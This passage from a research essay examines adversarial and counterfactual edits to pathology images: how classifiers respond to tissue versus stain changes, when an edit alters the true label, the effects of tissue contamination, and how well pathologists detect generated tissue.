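Even a perfect edit from "normal" to "tumour" changes many features at once. The nuclei grow, the glands lose their shape, the cells crowd together and the colour often shifts. If the classifier's score rises, any of these changes could be the reason.

*CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) starts with a specific change to the tissue, which may or may not change the prediction, whereas SCALE and MoPaDi start with a target prediction and look for tissue that produces it.

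Its generator is a diffusion model trained on about 1.4 million breast cancer tiles from 1,114 patients. It takes a map that shows where to put five kinds of cell, including tumour and inflammatory cells, and a list of 16 numbers that describe the size, shape, texture and colour of the nuclei. To change the size of the nuclei, Singhal and Rai alter only the numbers for size. They start the generator from the same random noise before and after the change, so the two tiles should differ only in the chosen property. To change the number of inflammatory cells, or to move them away from the tumour, they edit the map.

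The researchers checked whether the generated tiles matched the properties requested. Three cell-detection programs counted the cells in the tiles, and the rank correlation between the counts and the requested numbers was between 0.91 and 0.95. When the researchers changed one nuclear property in steps, the measured values were nearly always in the right order. The programs agreed less well with the requested types of cell (0.53 to 0.61). As a group, the tiles still differ measurably from real ones, and no pathologist has yet assessed them.

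Singhal and Rai then tested a classifier that uses UNI2-h features to sort breast cancers into four molecular subtypes. It performs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87. The middle column below gives the share of tiles for which the predicted subtype changed. The last column gives the average shift in the four probabilities, measured as half the sum of their absolute changes. A shift of 0 means the probabilities stayed the same, and 1 means all the probability moved to other subtypes.

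| Change to the tile | Predictions flipped | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Size of nuclei | 36.3% | 0.260 |
| Number of inflammatory cells | 36.2% | 0.257 |
| Brightness of stain | 35.1% | 0.246 |
| Shape of nuclei | 34.4% | 0.232 |
| Position of inflammatory cells | 24.3% | 0.158 |
| Rotation of the image | 15.4% | 0.109 |

Singhal and Rai call the first of these "nuclear enlargement", but it also includes shrinkage, because the settings ranged from two standard deviations below the starting size to two above it.

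On this view, a classifier should respond when the tissue changes, but not when only the preparation does. This classifier responds to both. Changing the size of the nuclei flipped 36% of predictions, and changing the brightness of the stain flipped 35%. Rotating the tile, which doesn't change the tissue or depend on the quality of the generator, flipped 15%.

### What a ratio of 1.28 means

Singhal and Rai condense these results into a Biology-to-Nuisance Ratio. The numerator is the average shift for the four changes to nuclei and inflammatory cells. The denominator is the average shift for stain and rotation:

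$$\text{BNR}=\frac{(0.260+0.232+0.257+0.158)/4}{(0.246+0.109)/2}=\frac{0.227}{0.177}\approx 1.28$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the classifier responds equally to both groups. A ratio of 1.28 means that its probabilities move 28% further, on average, when the tissue changes than when something irrelevant does. That is better than the ratios for the other two encoders tested on this task, CTransPath (1.14) and ResNet-50 (1.07), but 28% is a small difference for a tool meant to classify tissue.

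Even this margin depends on including rotation, which is an easy test for the classifier and makes up half of the denominator. With stain as the only nuisance, the ratio for UNI2-h drops to 0.227/0.246, or about 0.92, and the other two encoders also fall below 1. The reported 95% confidence interval, 1.25 to 1.31, accounts for chance in which patients were sampled but not for the choice of what to count as a nuisance, which evidently affects the ratio more.

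The comparison may be a little unfair to the classifier, though. CPathOGen measures colour in the nuclei, and dark nuclei can be a sign of disease, so a change in "stain brightness" might look partly like a change in the cells. It is also hard to say whether one standard deviation of brightness is as big a change as one of nuclear size.

A more basic problem is that the ratio measures how far the probabilities move but not in which direction. If larger nuclei pushed every tile towards the wrong subtype, the ratio would be just as high. Singhal and Rai can't easily fix this, because the subtypes come from gene activity, and a generated tile has no genes to measure. They say that the ratio doesn't measure whether the classifier is biologically correct. In their survival tests, the model with by far the highest ratio, 1.76, was worse at ranking patients by survival than UNI2-h, which had a ratio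 of 1.11.

The near tie between tissue and stain doesn't necessarily contradict MoPaDi, where structure contributed about seven times as much as stain. The studies used different classifiers and tasks, and they also measured different things. Žigutytė and colleagues measured how much of one particular edit's effect came from its stain, and that figure will be small if the edit barely changes the stain, even if the classifier is very sensitive to it. Singhal and Rai deliberately changed the stain, by up to two standard deviations, so the same classifier could easily produce both results.

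This is also why a successful edit in SCALE can't establish that a classifier uses the right evidence. It shows that tumour-like tissue is enough to raise the score, but other changes might be enough too. Classifiers built on UNI2-h followed SCALE's redrawn glands almost perfectly in the colon, yet Wang and colleagues' faint, fixed pattern left a classifier built on the same model doing little better than guessing.

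## Does the edit change the true label?

When Qin and colleagues redrew normal colon as tumour, the classifier's answer changed from "normal" to "tumour". That was a mistake only if "normal" was still the correct label after the edit. The three views differ on how an edit affects the correct label.

### What a size limit assumes

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, imagine an oracle $O$ that gives every image its true label. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is then any image $x'$ that someone has made so that the classifier disagrees with the oracle, $f(x')\neq O(x')$. Researchers seldom use this definition directly, because a person would have to label every altered image. They limit the size of the change instead, and assume that a small change keeps the label:

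$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;O(x')=O(x)$$

For a pathology image, the oracle is a competent pathologist, and $O(x')$ is the label they give the image. The pathologist may also decline to label an image that no longer shows anything recognisable, which is a risk with tissue edits too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that edits can break biological constraints, such as the shape of nuclei or the organisation of tissue, and that experts have to review the edits.

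It is safe to assume that a change of half a grey level leaves the true label intact, but less safe at strengths that researchers routinely use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked small photographs with a limit of 8/255, which some pathology work also uses. They estimate that about 10% of the attacked photographs no longer fitted their original labels. The figure may be lower for ordinary networks, because they attacked an adversarially trained network, and attacks on such networks tend to add features of another class. The estimate also comes from a small human study of everyday objects, so it is weak evidence about tissue.

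There is much less reason to assume that a tissue edit leaves the true label unchanged, because someone who draws a tumour nucleus is usually trying to change what the image shows.

### Five tumour cells

Foote and colleagues, for example, labelled a tile positive if it contained at least five tumour cells and negative if it contained none. Their tiles were 224 pixels wide at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, so each covered a square of tissue 56 micrometres across.

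Adding five convincing tumour nuclei to a negative tile makes it positive by definition, so a classifier that still labels it negative is wrong. If the edit adds only one to four, the tile belongs to neither class. Both outputs of a binary classifier are then incorrect, so it makes little sense to say that an attack succeeded or failed.

Clinical rules have thresholds as well. Allison (2026), in *Protocol for the Examination of Resection Specimens from Patients with Invasive Carcinoma*, gives the College of American Pathologists' rules for breast cancer, including these for lymph nodes:

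| Tumour in the node | Name | Does the node count as positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 mm, or up to 200 cells | Isolated tumour cells | No |
| More than 0.2 mm and up to 2 mm, or more than 200 cells | Micrometastasis | Yes |
| More than 2 mm | Macrometastasis | Yes |

Suppose an edit adds the five nuclei to the image of a lymph node with no other tumour. The tile becomes positive under Foote and colleagues' rule, and so does the slide if one positive tile is enough. But the node still counts as negative for staging. Whether the edit changes the true label therefore depends on which of these labels the classifier is supposed to report.

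The categories matter for treatment. According to ICCR, an international body that standardises cancer reports, the amount of tumour in the nodes helps determine whether a surgeon should remove more of them from the armpit. An edit of a few cells could change the category. The protocol measures a deposit by the longest dimension of any group of touching cells. Two clusters of 0.15 mm, end to end with a narrow gap between them, count as isolated tumour cells. If an edit fills the gap with a few more cells, the clusters become a single deposit of about 0.3 mm, which is a micrometastasis.

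A single dividing cell can change the grade of a breast cancer. The pathologist scores gland formation, the look of the nuclei and the number of dividing cells from 1 to 3 each, and adds the scores. With a microscope field 0.50 mm wide, seven dividing cells in ten fields score 1 and eight score 2. An eighth dividing cell can therefore raise the total from 5 to 6, which moves the cancer from grade 1 to grade 2. Ten such fields cover about 2 square millimetres, or 625 of Foote and colleagues' tiles.

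These thresholds are less sharp in practice than their definitions suggest. Allison calls the 200-cell limit a guideline and tells pathologists to use their judgement near it. If an edit leaves an image close to a threshold, competent pathologists may disagree about its label.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose that a classifier was right about the original image, and that the altered image still has a clear label. There are four possible outcomes:

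| | Image label stays the same | Image label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier's answer stays the same** | Correct: the classifier ignores an irrelevant change | Excessive invariance: the classifier misses a relevant change |
| **Classifier's answer changes** | Oversensitivity: the classifier reacts to an irrelevant change | Correct about the image, if the new answer matches the new label |

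Foote and colleagues' noise belongs at the bottom left. SCALE's edits belong at the bottom right if a pathologist would agree with the new answer.

Most research on attacks concerns oversensitivity. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the opposite error. They built a network that can run backwards, turning its internal numbers into an image. Only some of those numbers, one for each class, determine the answer. They combined these numbers from one photograph with the rest from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 classes. They got a similar result with a standard network by using gradients.

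Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which doesn't push a network to use all the evidence in an image once some of it is enough. A tumour classifier could do well on its training slides by relying only on large, dark nuclei. If someone then rearranged the glands into a malignant pattern without making the nuclei larger or darker, the classifier's prediction might not change.

There is some evidence of both errors in pathology. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests slide classifiers by adding and removing regions of tissue. The results suggest that metastasis detectors can overlook small tumours and can also be misled by tumour-free tissue.

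Jacobsen and colleagues also point out that the same altered image can be an example of either error, depending on the original image. Suppose a pathologist clearly sees tumour in an altered tile that a classifier labels "normal". The classifier is oversensitive if the tile originally showed tumour and someone added noise, but excessively invariant if the tile was originally normal and someone drew in the tumour.

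Whether "normal" is correct for the patient, though, depends on how the image was edited. It is wrong if noise concealed a real tumour, but correct if the only tumour was drawn into the image. Even then, the correct answer isn't evidence that the classifier can recognise tumours, since it would presumably miss a real one that looked the same.

### Why fixing one error can cause the other

The obvious remedy for oversensitivity is to train a classifier to ignore all changes up to some size. Tramèr and colleagues show why this can backfire. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different valid label:

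$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ has a different valid label}\}$$

If the classifier ignores changes only up to $\varepsilon^*$, a larger but harmless change may still fool it. If it ignores changes beyond $\varepsilon^*$, it also ignores at least one that alters the true label. This dilemma arises because harmless changes aren't always smaller than meaningful ones under common measures of size. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by an L2 norm of 19, but random noise with the same norm is imperceptible.

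Something similar happens with tissue. Suppose the five nuclei on the negative tile are round, 10 micrometres across, and darker than the background by 0.3 in every colour channel, on a scale of 0 to 1. Together they cover about an eighth of the tile, and the edit has an L2 norm of about 41. Darkening the whole tile by 27 grey levels out of 255 has the same norm, and a heavier stain could darken it by roughly that much without adding any cells. A classifier that ignored every change of this size would be robust to the darker stain, but it would also miss five new tumour cells.

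The L∞ norm does separate these two changes, because the nuclei alter pixel values by about 77 levels and the stain by only 27. But it fails on others, such as a speck of black dust, which can alter a few pixels by 200 levels without changing the true label. A better measure will probably be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always ranks harmless changes below meaningful ones is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because you could then label any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

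They tested the trade-off on handwritten digits. A program altered 100 digits by moving them towards the nearest example of another digit, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1 (an L∞ limit of 0.4), 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

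One classifier in the test had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change within that limit could move it from the original label. The proof is valid, but people sometimes no longer consider the original label correct after the change. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the program's altered digits, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones.

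Classifiers without adversarial training were better at following changes in the true label. Among digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network matched the new label 33% of the time, while one adversarially trained at that strength never did. This comparison rests on few images, since only 21 of the 100 alterations at 0.3 met the 70% rule. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports that robust training made classifiers more vulnerable to changes in the true label.

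I would be cautious about applying this to pathology. A limit of 0.4 is about 100 grey levels, far larger than the changes used in most pathology work. Tramèr and colleagues did find some extra invariance in networks trained against changes below 0.1, but digits are simple white strokes on black, and a small change can easily turn one digit into another.

Their explanation may also apply to tissue. In their set of digits, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small perturbations can't change that number much. Robust training therefore makes a classifier rely on it more, although it has little to do with what makes an 8. A hospital's stain could have the same effect on slides. If the stain accompanies a diagnosis in the training data and differs too much from other stains for a small perturbation to hide it, adversarial training might make a classifier rely on it more.

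### Real tissue from the wrong patient

An edit can also be as realistic as possible without changing the diagnosis. A natural example is a scrap of one patient's tissue that ends up on another patient's slide. According to Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’* (2024), a pathologist who reads 80 to 100 slides a day can expect to see two or three with this contamination. Pathologists learn to recognise the foreign tissue and ignore it.

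Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, tested whether slide classifiers also ignore contaminating tissue. They trained four models that use attention to combine tiles, three on placenta and one to detect cancer in prostate needle biopsies. They then computed features for tiles from slides of other tissue and added them to the features of the patient's tiles, without removing or changing any of the original features.

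Bladder tissue had the largest effect on the prostate model:

| Added to biopsies without cancer | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 314 |
| Random bladder tiles, 10 for every 100 of prostate | about 51 |
| Random bladder tiles, as many as of prostate | about 197 |
| The ten bladder tiles with the most attention | 306 of 316 |

The last row is a false positive rate of 97%, from tissue that Irmakci and colleagues measure at 0.033 square millimetres. (The tile size and magnification they give for this model imply about 0.14, which is still far below the 1 square millimetre of an average contaminant.)

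Attention pooling makes this possible because any weight the foreign tiles gain is taken from the patient's own tiles. In one biopsy with random bladder tissue added, three of the four tiles with the most attention were bladder. The rule that one positive tile makes a slide positive also depends on every tile coming from the patient.

This may not be simple oversensitivity, because the "bladder" slide came from a low-grade bladder tumour, which is visible in all ten selected tiles. A classifier that reports cancer has therefore detected a real tumour, though in tissue from the wrong organ. The biopsy still shows no prostate cancer, so the classifier is wrong if that is what the label records. But if the label records any tumour on the slide, the edit has changed it to positive.

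Irmakci and colleagues did not ask pathologists to read the contaminated slides. This would have been difficult because they combined lists of features and never made an image. They expect pathologists to identify the bladder tissue because residents must learn to do this. That is reasonable for a large piece of tissue, but a pathologist might struggle to identify the organ from ten isolated tiles.

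Other results avoid the complication, because the added tissue contained no tumour. Adding one tile of benign prostate for every 100 of placenta lowered the balanced accuracy of a model that detects blood vessel damage from 0.74 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding 20 tiles of fresh blood for every 100 of placenta increased the number of slides on which another model falsely detected placental clots from 4 to about 26. A true clot has visible layers that fresh blood lacks, and pathologists learn to tell the two apart.

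Attackers are still hypothetical, but contaminants are, as Irmakci and colleagues write, "already inside the building". They also say their method needs no access to the model. That is true of the random tiles, but they chose the ten most damaging tiles using the model's attention weights.

Contaminants can mislead pathologists too. Irmakci and colleagues cite surveys that found contaminants on up to 3% of slides and judged 0.4% of those contaminants to carry a high risk of misdiagnosis. For a laboratory that makes a million slides a year, that would be up to 120 slides. If a pathologist reasonably mistakes another patient's tumour for this patient's, the accidental contamination has changed the image label but not the patient label, as a perfect forgery would.

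### Altered X-rays with the same diagnosis

Image generators can also change a classifier's answer without changing the diagnosis. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked X-ray classifiers with a diffusion model that redraws an image according to a text prompt. The prompt contained a made-up word, and they adjusted how the software encodes the prompt until the redrawn X-ray fooled the classifier. They left the diffusion model unchanged, which keeps the result close to the kind of image it normally produces.

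The AUROC fell from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56 across three classifiers that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. It fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49 across three classifiers that look for many diseases at once.

Pal and colleagues recognise that such an attack succeeds trivially if it changes how the disease looks, so they asked a clinician to read the altered X-rays. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis test and 73.8% in the multi-disease test. Most of the atelectasis errors therefore seem to be genuine oversensitivity, even though the generator that made the changes can draw realistic anatomy.

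The clinician's reading changed for about a quarter of the images, and for some of those the classifier's new answer may have been correct. Pal and colleagues scored the classifiers against the original labels, so the fall in AUROC probably overstates how badly they failed. But because the clinician had to judge many diseases, some readings might have changed even if they had seen the same unaltered X-ray twice. With only one clinician and no figures for repeat readings, we can't tell how many of the changes the edits caused.

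The same uncertainty affects their defence. They retrained classifiers on altered X-rays with the original labels attached, which raised the AUROC under attack from 0.44 to at most 0.54. If some of those X-rays showed a different disease, the retraining taught the classifier to ignore signs of that disease.

### Right about the image, wrong about the patient

If an edit adds an undetectable fake metastasis to an image of a healthy lymph node, relabelling the image doesn't settle what the true label is. A classifier that outputs "metastasis" describes the image correctly, but the patient's lymph node is still healthy.

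An edited image that both the classifier and the pathologist label as tumour isn't an adversarial example by the oracle's definition, so someone who studies noise can set it aside. Someone who makes counterfactual images would be pleased that the classifier recognised the tumour. For someone who worries about forgery, it is the worst possible outcome, because the patient may get treatment for a cancer they don't have. All three can accept these facts and still disagree about which label the classifier should match.

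I think the image label is the fairer standard for a classifier that receives only pixels. If a forgery is perfect, the same image could have come from a patient who does have a metastasis. The classifier must label identical images the same way, so it will be wrong about one of the two patients. As long as real metastases are much more common than forged ones, "metastasis" is the better label. The argument is weaker if the forgery is imperfect and leaves traces that software could detect.

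A hospital, by contrast, has the glass slide, the wax block and the patient, so it can reasonably be judged against the patient label.

The choice of standard can change which classifier scores best. Suppose researchers draw convincing tumours on normal slides and score classifiers against the original labels, as they would after adding noise. A classifier that can't recognise tumours could then get the best score. To detect this, they would also have to test the same classifier on real tumours of similar size and appearance.

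### Settling a disputed case

Blinded relabelling is the best evidence in a dispute about what an altered image shows. Foote and colleagues' reader test is a useful model because their pathologist applied the same five-cell rule that had produced the original labels and judged every tile twice. The repeats help to show how often a reader gives different answers for the same tile. A test of tissue edits would ideally include several pathologists, tiles from both classes, and the option to answer "neither", which the five-cell rule needs anyway.

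Software can do part of the checking, as it did for Singhal and Rai's generated tiles. But confirming that a tile has larger nuclei doesn't establish that it now shows a different disease.

Re-examining an unaltered image sometimes shows that its label is wrong. *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images* (2017) shows tumour cells on two slides that a public dataset had labelled "Normal". A classifier that correctly flagged these slides would have been scored as wrong.

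Settling a dispute about the patient requires re-examining the tissue. In *Occult axillary lymph node metastases are of no prognostic significance*, researchers cut new sections from the lymph nodes of 477 breast cancer patients whose nodes had been reported as free of tumour, and applied more sensitive stains. They found tumour in 60 patients. In 10 of them, it was also visible on the original section, but the first reader had missed it. In the other 50, the original section showed no tumour even on a second look, so the label was negative for the image but positive for the patient, even though no one had altered the image.

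The same study shows why a new section can't always expose a forgery. Some of the deposits were only a few cells, and a deposit that small may appear on one section and be absent from the next. If a suspicious image shows a tiny metastasis and a new section doesn't, the metastasis could still be real. Rescanning the original glass slide is a more direct test, because it shows whether the cells are on that slide.

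Even the original tissue can be misleading, because tumour from elsewhere can get into the wax block. Anderson, Amin and Bernacki (2022) report such a case in *Successful identification of a neoplastic tissue contaminant in surgical pathology*. A new scan would have shown the foreign tumour, and a new section might have too. They had to trace where the tumour came from to establish that it wasn't the patient's.

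## Can pathologists tell that tissue has been added?

A forged metastasis changes the image label only if a competent pathologist would take it for a real one. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by asking pathologists to tell real tiles from computer-generated ones. These tests measure whether pathologists can spot a generated image, but not what disease they would see in it or whether they would change a patient's diagnosis because of it.

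How well pathologists spot fake tiles in a test may not show how often those tiles would mislead them in diagnosis. A pathologist who knows that half the tiles in a test are fake may reject one because of its odd red blood cells, yet diagnose carcinoma from the same tile in ordinary work. Another may accept a generated tile as real and see only healthy tissue in it.

### Real or generated?

*Optimized generation of high-resolution phantom images using cGAN* (Senaras, Niazi and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test. The researchers wanted artificial breast cancer images with a known number of nuclei stained for Ki-67, a protein in dividing cells, so that they could test counting software. Three pathologists each judged 30 images, half of them generated, and got 10, 18 and 15 right. The headline figure of 44.7% is the estimated probability that an average reader would do better than guessing,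 not the readers' accuracy.

An image analyst who took the same test correctly labelled all ten images in one set "synthetic", then gave the same label to nearly every image in a set that was entirely real. So a high score on fakes alone may only mean that the reader tends to call images synthetic.

Alrasheed and colleagues were interested in forgery from the start. They gave one pathologist 60 colon tiles, told her that half were real, and asked her to explain her rejections. She accepted 10 of the 30 fakes, caught 17 and was unsure about 3. She also rejected 13 of the 30 real tiles. The faults she named in the fakes included:

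- cells that varied too much in size
- nuclei with odd shapes or lobes, or without clear gaps between them
- naked nuclei, without a visible cell body, lying in mucin
- misshapen red blood cells
- poorly defined spaces between cells

The result depended heavily on the generator. One called StyleGAN2 fooled her with 6 tiles out of 10, and another, PathologyGAN, with none.

Some of these faults are weak evidence of forgery, because all the tiles came from or imitated slides of colon cancer, and real cancer cells also vary in size and have misshapen nuclei. That may be why she rejected so many real tiles, though Alrasheed and colleagues give her reasons only for the fakes.

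Later studies mostly used diffusion models. *A Morphology Focused Diffusion Probabilistic Model for Synthesis of Histopathology Images* (2022) reports that neither a pathologist nor a trainee could tell its synthetic tiles from real ones. In *DiffInfinite* (2023), ten pathologists did somewhat better, getting 63% correct, but they rated their confidence at only 2.2 on a scale of 1 to 7.

The largest study is *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024), in which 816 people each judged 16 images of mouse kidney. The "experts", who were people familiar with tissue images, got 69.3% right, and people who had never seen one got 54.5%. Most of the experts were probably students, so practising pathologists might do better. But a forger could make better fakes, because the generator in this study learned from only 3 or 15 real images. Participants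 found the fakes based on 3 images easier to classify than real tissue, and the fakes based on 15 images harder.

In *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals* (Nguyen, Panwar and colleagues, 2025), four pathologists each judged whether 80 tiles of kidney cancer were real or generated. Half were generated. The pathologists correctly judged 45% of the low-grade tiles and 56% of the high-grade ones, which is about what guessing would give.

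*Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025) makes a stronger claim on less evidence. One pathologist correctly identified 12 of 20 generated lymph node tiles but also mistook 14 of 20 real ones for generated. The paper treats results like this as "strong evidence for the clinical authenticity" of its images, but this result suggests that the pathologist was suspicious of the tiles in general more than it suggests anything about the generated ones.

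In *A Semantically Enhanced Generative Foundation Model Improves Pathological Image Synthesis* (Guan, Fan and colleagues, 2025), three pathologists judged 500 real and 500 generated tiles for each of four generators. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of fakes that readers catch with the share of tiles they call fake that are fake. The score was 81.0% for the least convincing generator and 66.4% for the most convincing.

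We can't tell from the F1 score of 66.4% alone whether readers could distinguish fake tiles from real ones. A reader who called every tile fake would score 66.7%. A reader who caught half the fakes and never mistook a real tile for a fake would get the same score, but would be right about 75% of the tiles.

### How many judgements it takes

"No better than chance" can mean that readers see no difference, or that the study was too small to reveal one. For a reader who guesses, the 95% margin of error after $n$ independent judgements is roughly

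$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n}}$$

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, four pathologists each judged 80 tiles, which gives 320 judgements and a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. The pathologists' overall accuracy was about 50.5%, so their true accuracy could plausibly be from 45% to 56%. This is good evidence that they couldn't recognise most of these fakes, but it doesn't rule out a slight ability to spot them.

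A study needs about 190 judgements to have an 80% chance of showing that pathologists do better than guessing if their true accuracy is 60%, and about 780 if it is 55%. With 40 judgements, it has that chance only if their true accuracy is about 72% or higher.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because judgements of the same tile aren't independent. If a tile has an obvious flaw, all four pathologists may catch it. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between judgements of the same tile, 320 judgements would carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

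The same calculation for other studies gives these intervals, again treating every judgement as independent:

| | Judgements | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senaras and colleagues, pathologists only | 90 | 48% | 38–58% |
| Alrasheed and colleagues, "unsure" counted as wrong | 60 | 57% | 44–68% |
| *DiffInfinite*, if all ten pathologists judged all 60 images | 600 | 63% | 59–67% |
| Hartung and colleagues, experienced participants | 8,416 | 69% | 68–70% |
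| Nguyen and colleagues | 320 | about 50% | 45–56% |
| *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology*, lymph nodes | 40 | 45% | 31–60% |

The two studies with the most judgements both found that readers could do better than guessing. This is a reason to distrust claims of perfect realism based on one pathologist and a few dozen tiles, although the studies also used different generators, which may explain some of the difference in results.

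Some researchers acknowledge that their tests may have missed a real difference. *Automated carotid artery atherosclerotic inflammation segmentation in PET using MSR-Net* (2026) reports that five readers picked out the real scan in 54 of 100 pairs, and warns that the data are also consistent with a true accuracy of about 63%. By contrast, *A large-scale internal validation study of unsupervised virtual trichrome staining technologies* passes its artificial stains if a statistical test finds no significant difference, which is more likely with a small sample.

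A hospital would need readers who do much better than chance, though. The experienced participants in Hartung and colleagues' study caught 69% of fakes but also mistook 31% of real images for fakes. If one image in 1,000 were forged, readers like these would raise about 450 false alarms for every forgery they caught.

### What pathologists see in generated tissue

A generated tile matters to a patient only if it shows something that affects the diagnosis. *Deepfake histological images for enhancing digital pathology* (2022) describes a survey that asked four pathologists to say whether each prostate image was real, to rate its quality, and, as a separate question, to give its Gleason grade, the standard grade for prostate cancer.

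Nguyen and colleagues also asked pathologists to grade the kidney tiles as low or high. Those who couldn't tell real tiles from generated ones graded both kinds with about 92% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correct answers came from a classifier, but the results were similar when they came from individual pathologists.

This is the closest existing evidence that an edit can change a diagnosis without looking false. Nguyen and colleagues generated the tiles by shifting real ones towards a lower or higher grade. In their wider set of generated tiles, nuclei were smaller than real ones at low grades and larger at high grades, so the grade may have been unusually easy to read. Some nuclei also appeared or vanished during the shift. The researchers call these "ghost nuclei" and excluded them from their analysis of what had changed, but didn't ask pathologists to look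 for them.

A study of bone marrow had nearly the opposite result. In *Artificial intelligence differentiates prefibrotic primary myelofibrosis with thrombocytosis from essential thrombocythemia*, Srisuwananukorn, Loscocco and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate two chronic blood cancers that look alike. They then showed three specialists 80 tiles, half real and half generated, all of which the classifier had labelled as intended. The specialists didn't know which tiles were real, and could suggest another diagnosis or decline to answer.

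| | Readings | Chose one of the two diseases | Agreed with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tiles, both diseases | 120 | 96 | 73 |
| Generated early myelofibrosis | 60 | 41 | 32 |
| Generated essential thrombocythaemia | 60 | 25 | 3 |

The specialists chose the wrong one of the two diseases for the generated thrombocythaemia tiles 22 times out of 25. Those tiles contained more fat than real ones (45.7% compared with 38.2%), and the classifier may have been using fat as a sign of the disease. The official criteria emphasise other features, especially the look of the cells that make platelets.

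This diagnosis is hard even with real tissue, and harder from a single highly magnified tile. Still, the result shows that generated tissue can get the intended label from a classifier without convincing a pathologist. An edit guided only by a classifier's score could also fail to convince a pathologist, whose disagreement with the classifier might protect the patient.

None of these tests asked for a patient's diagnosis, and neither did Qin and colleagues' review of SCALE.

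### Why an expert can be misled

Pathologists distinguish grades 1 to 3 of this kidney cancer by the size of the nuclei and the prominence of the nucleoli. If an edit enlarges the nuclei and nucleoli, a pathologist who applies these criteria correctly will report a higher grade.

Expertise can still help if the generator gets something else wrong. For example, the pathologist in Alrasheed and colleagues' study noticed the shape of the red blood cells, which has little to do with whether a colon tile shows cancer. But she would have had no particular reason to study it in routine work.

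A fake image can also look too perfect. RSNA lists overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very uniform blood vessels as common features of AI-generated X-rays. *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models* acknowledges that its generated tiles have unusually consistent staining and few preparation flaws. Pathologists are used to ignoring folds and uneven stain, but they have much less practice treating the absence of these flaws as suspicious.

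Hartung and colleagues think their participants probably caught more fakes because they knew to expect some. In RSNA's X-ray study, fewer than half of the radiologists who hadn't been warned noticed anything. Something strange on a pathology slide also has more likely explanations than forgery, such as poor preparation or tissue from another patient.

Finally, a tile shows little of the surrounding tissue. Nguyen and colleagues' tiles were about 112 micrometres across, too small to show whether a suspicious gland fits the tissue around it. The virtual staining study tested three image sizes because larger images are more likely to contain a revealing artefact. But a lack of context can also make real tissue look suspicious, and *DiffInfinite* points out that pathologists don't normally judge fragments of a slide in isolation. Tile studies may therefore underestimate how well pathologists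 would detect a forgery in practice, and may also overestimate how often pathologists would reject real tissue.

In *Diffusion-based generation of Histopathological Whole Slide Images at a Gigapixel scale*, Harb, Pock and Müller (2023) generated whole-slide images of breast cancer up to 65,536 pixels on a side. Their diffusion model first produced a small overview of the tissue, then doubled its resolution seven times, adding detail each time. Three pathologists rated 20 real and 20 generated slides from 0 ("real") to 100 ("synthetic") and couldn't consistently tell them apart. Harb and colleagues give no overall accuracy and acknowledge that the sample was small.

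The surrounding tissue evidently didn't make these fakes obvious, even to readers who were looking for them. But a local edit, unlike a slide generated entirely by one model, has a border between real and forged tissue, where a mismatch in stain or sharpness could expose it. Still, the rest of the slide is genuine, so most of what the pathologist checks will look right.

### Faint noise and human vision

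Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that perturbations that fooled many different vision models also influenced people who had limited time to look. This is an exception to the usual assumption that invisible noise affects only the classifier.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, measured the size of such effects. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw photographs, each followed by a distracting pattern, and chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". The attack strength was 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% interval) than for photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down.

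Even with unlimited time, people misclassified 13.5% of the attacked photographs of cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation may simply have covered useful parts of the animals in some photographs.

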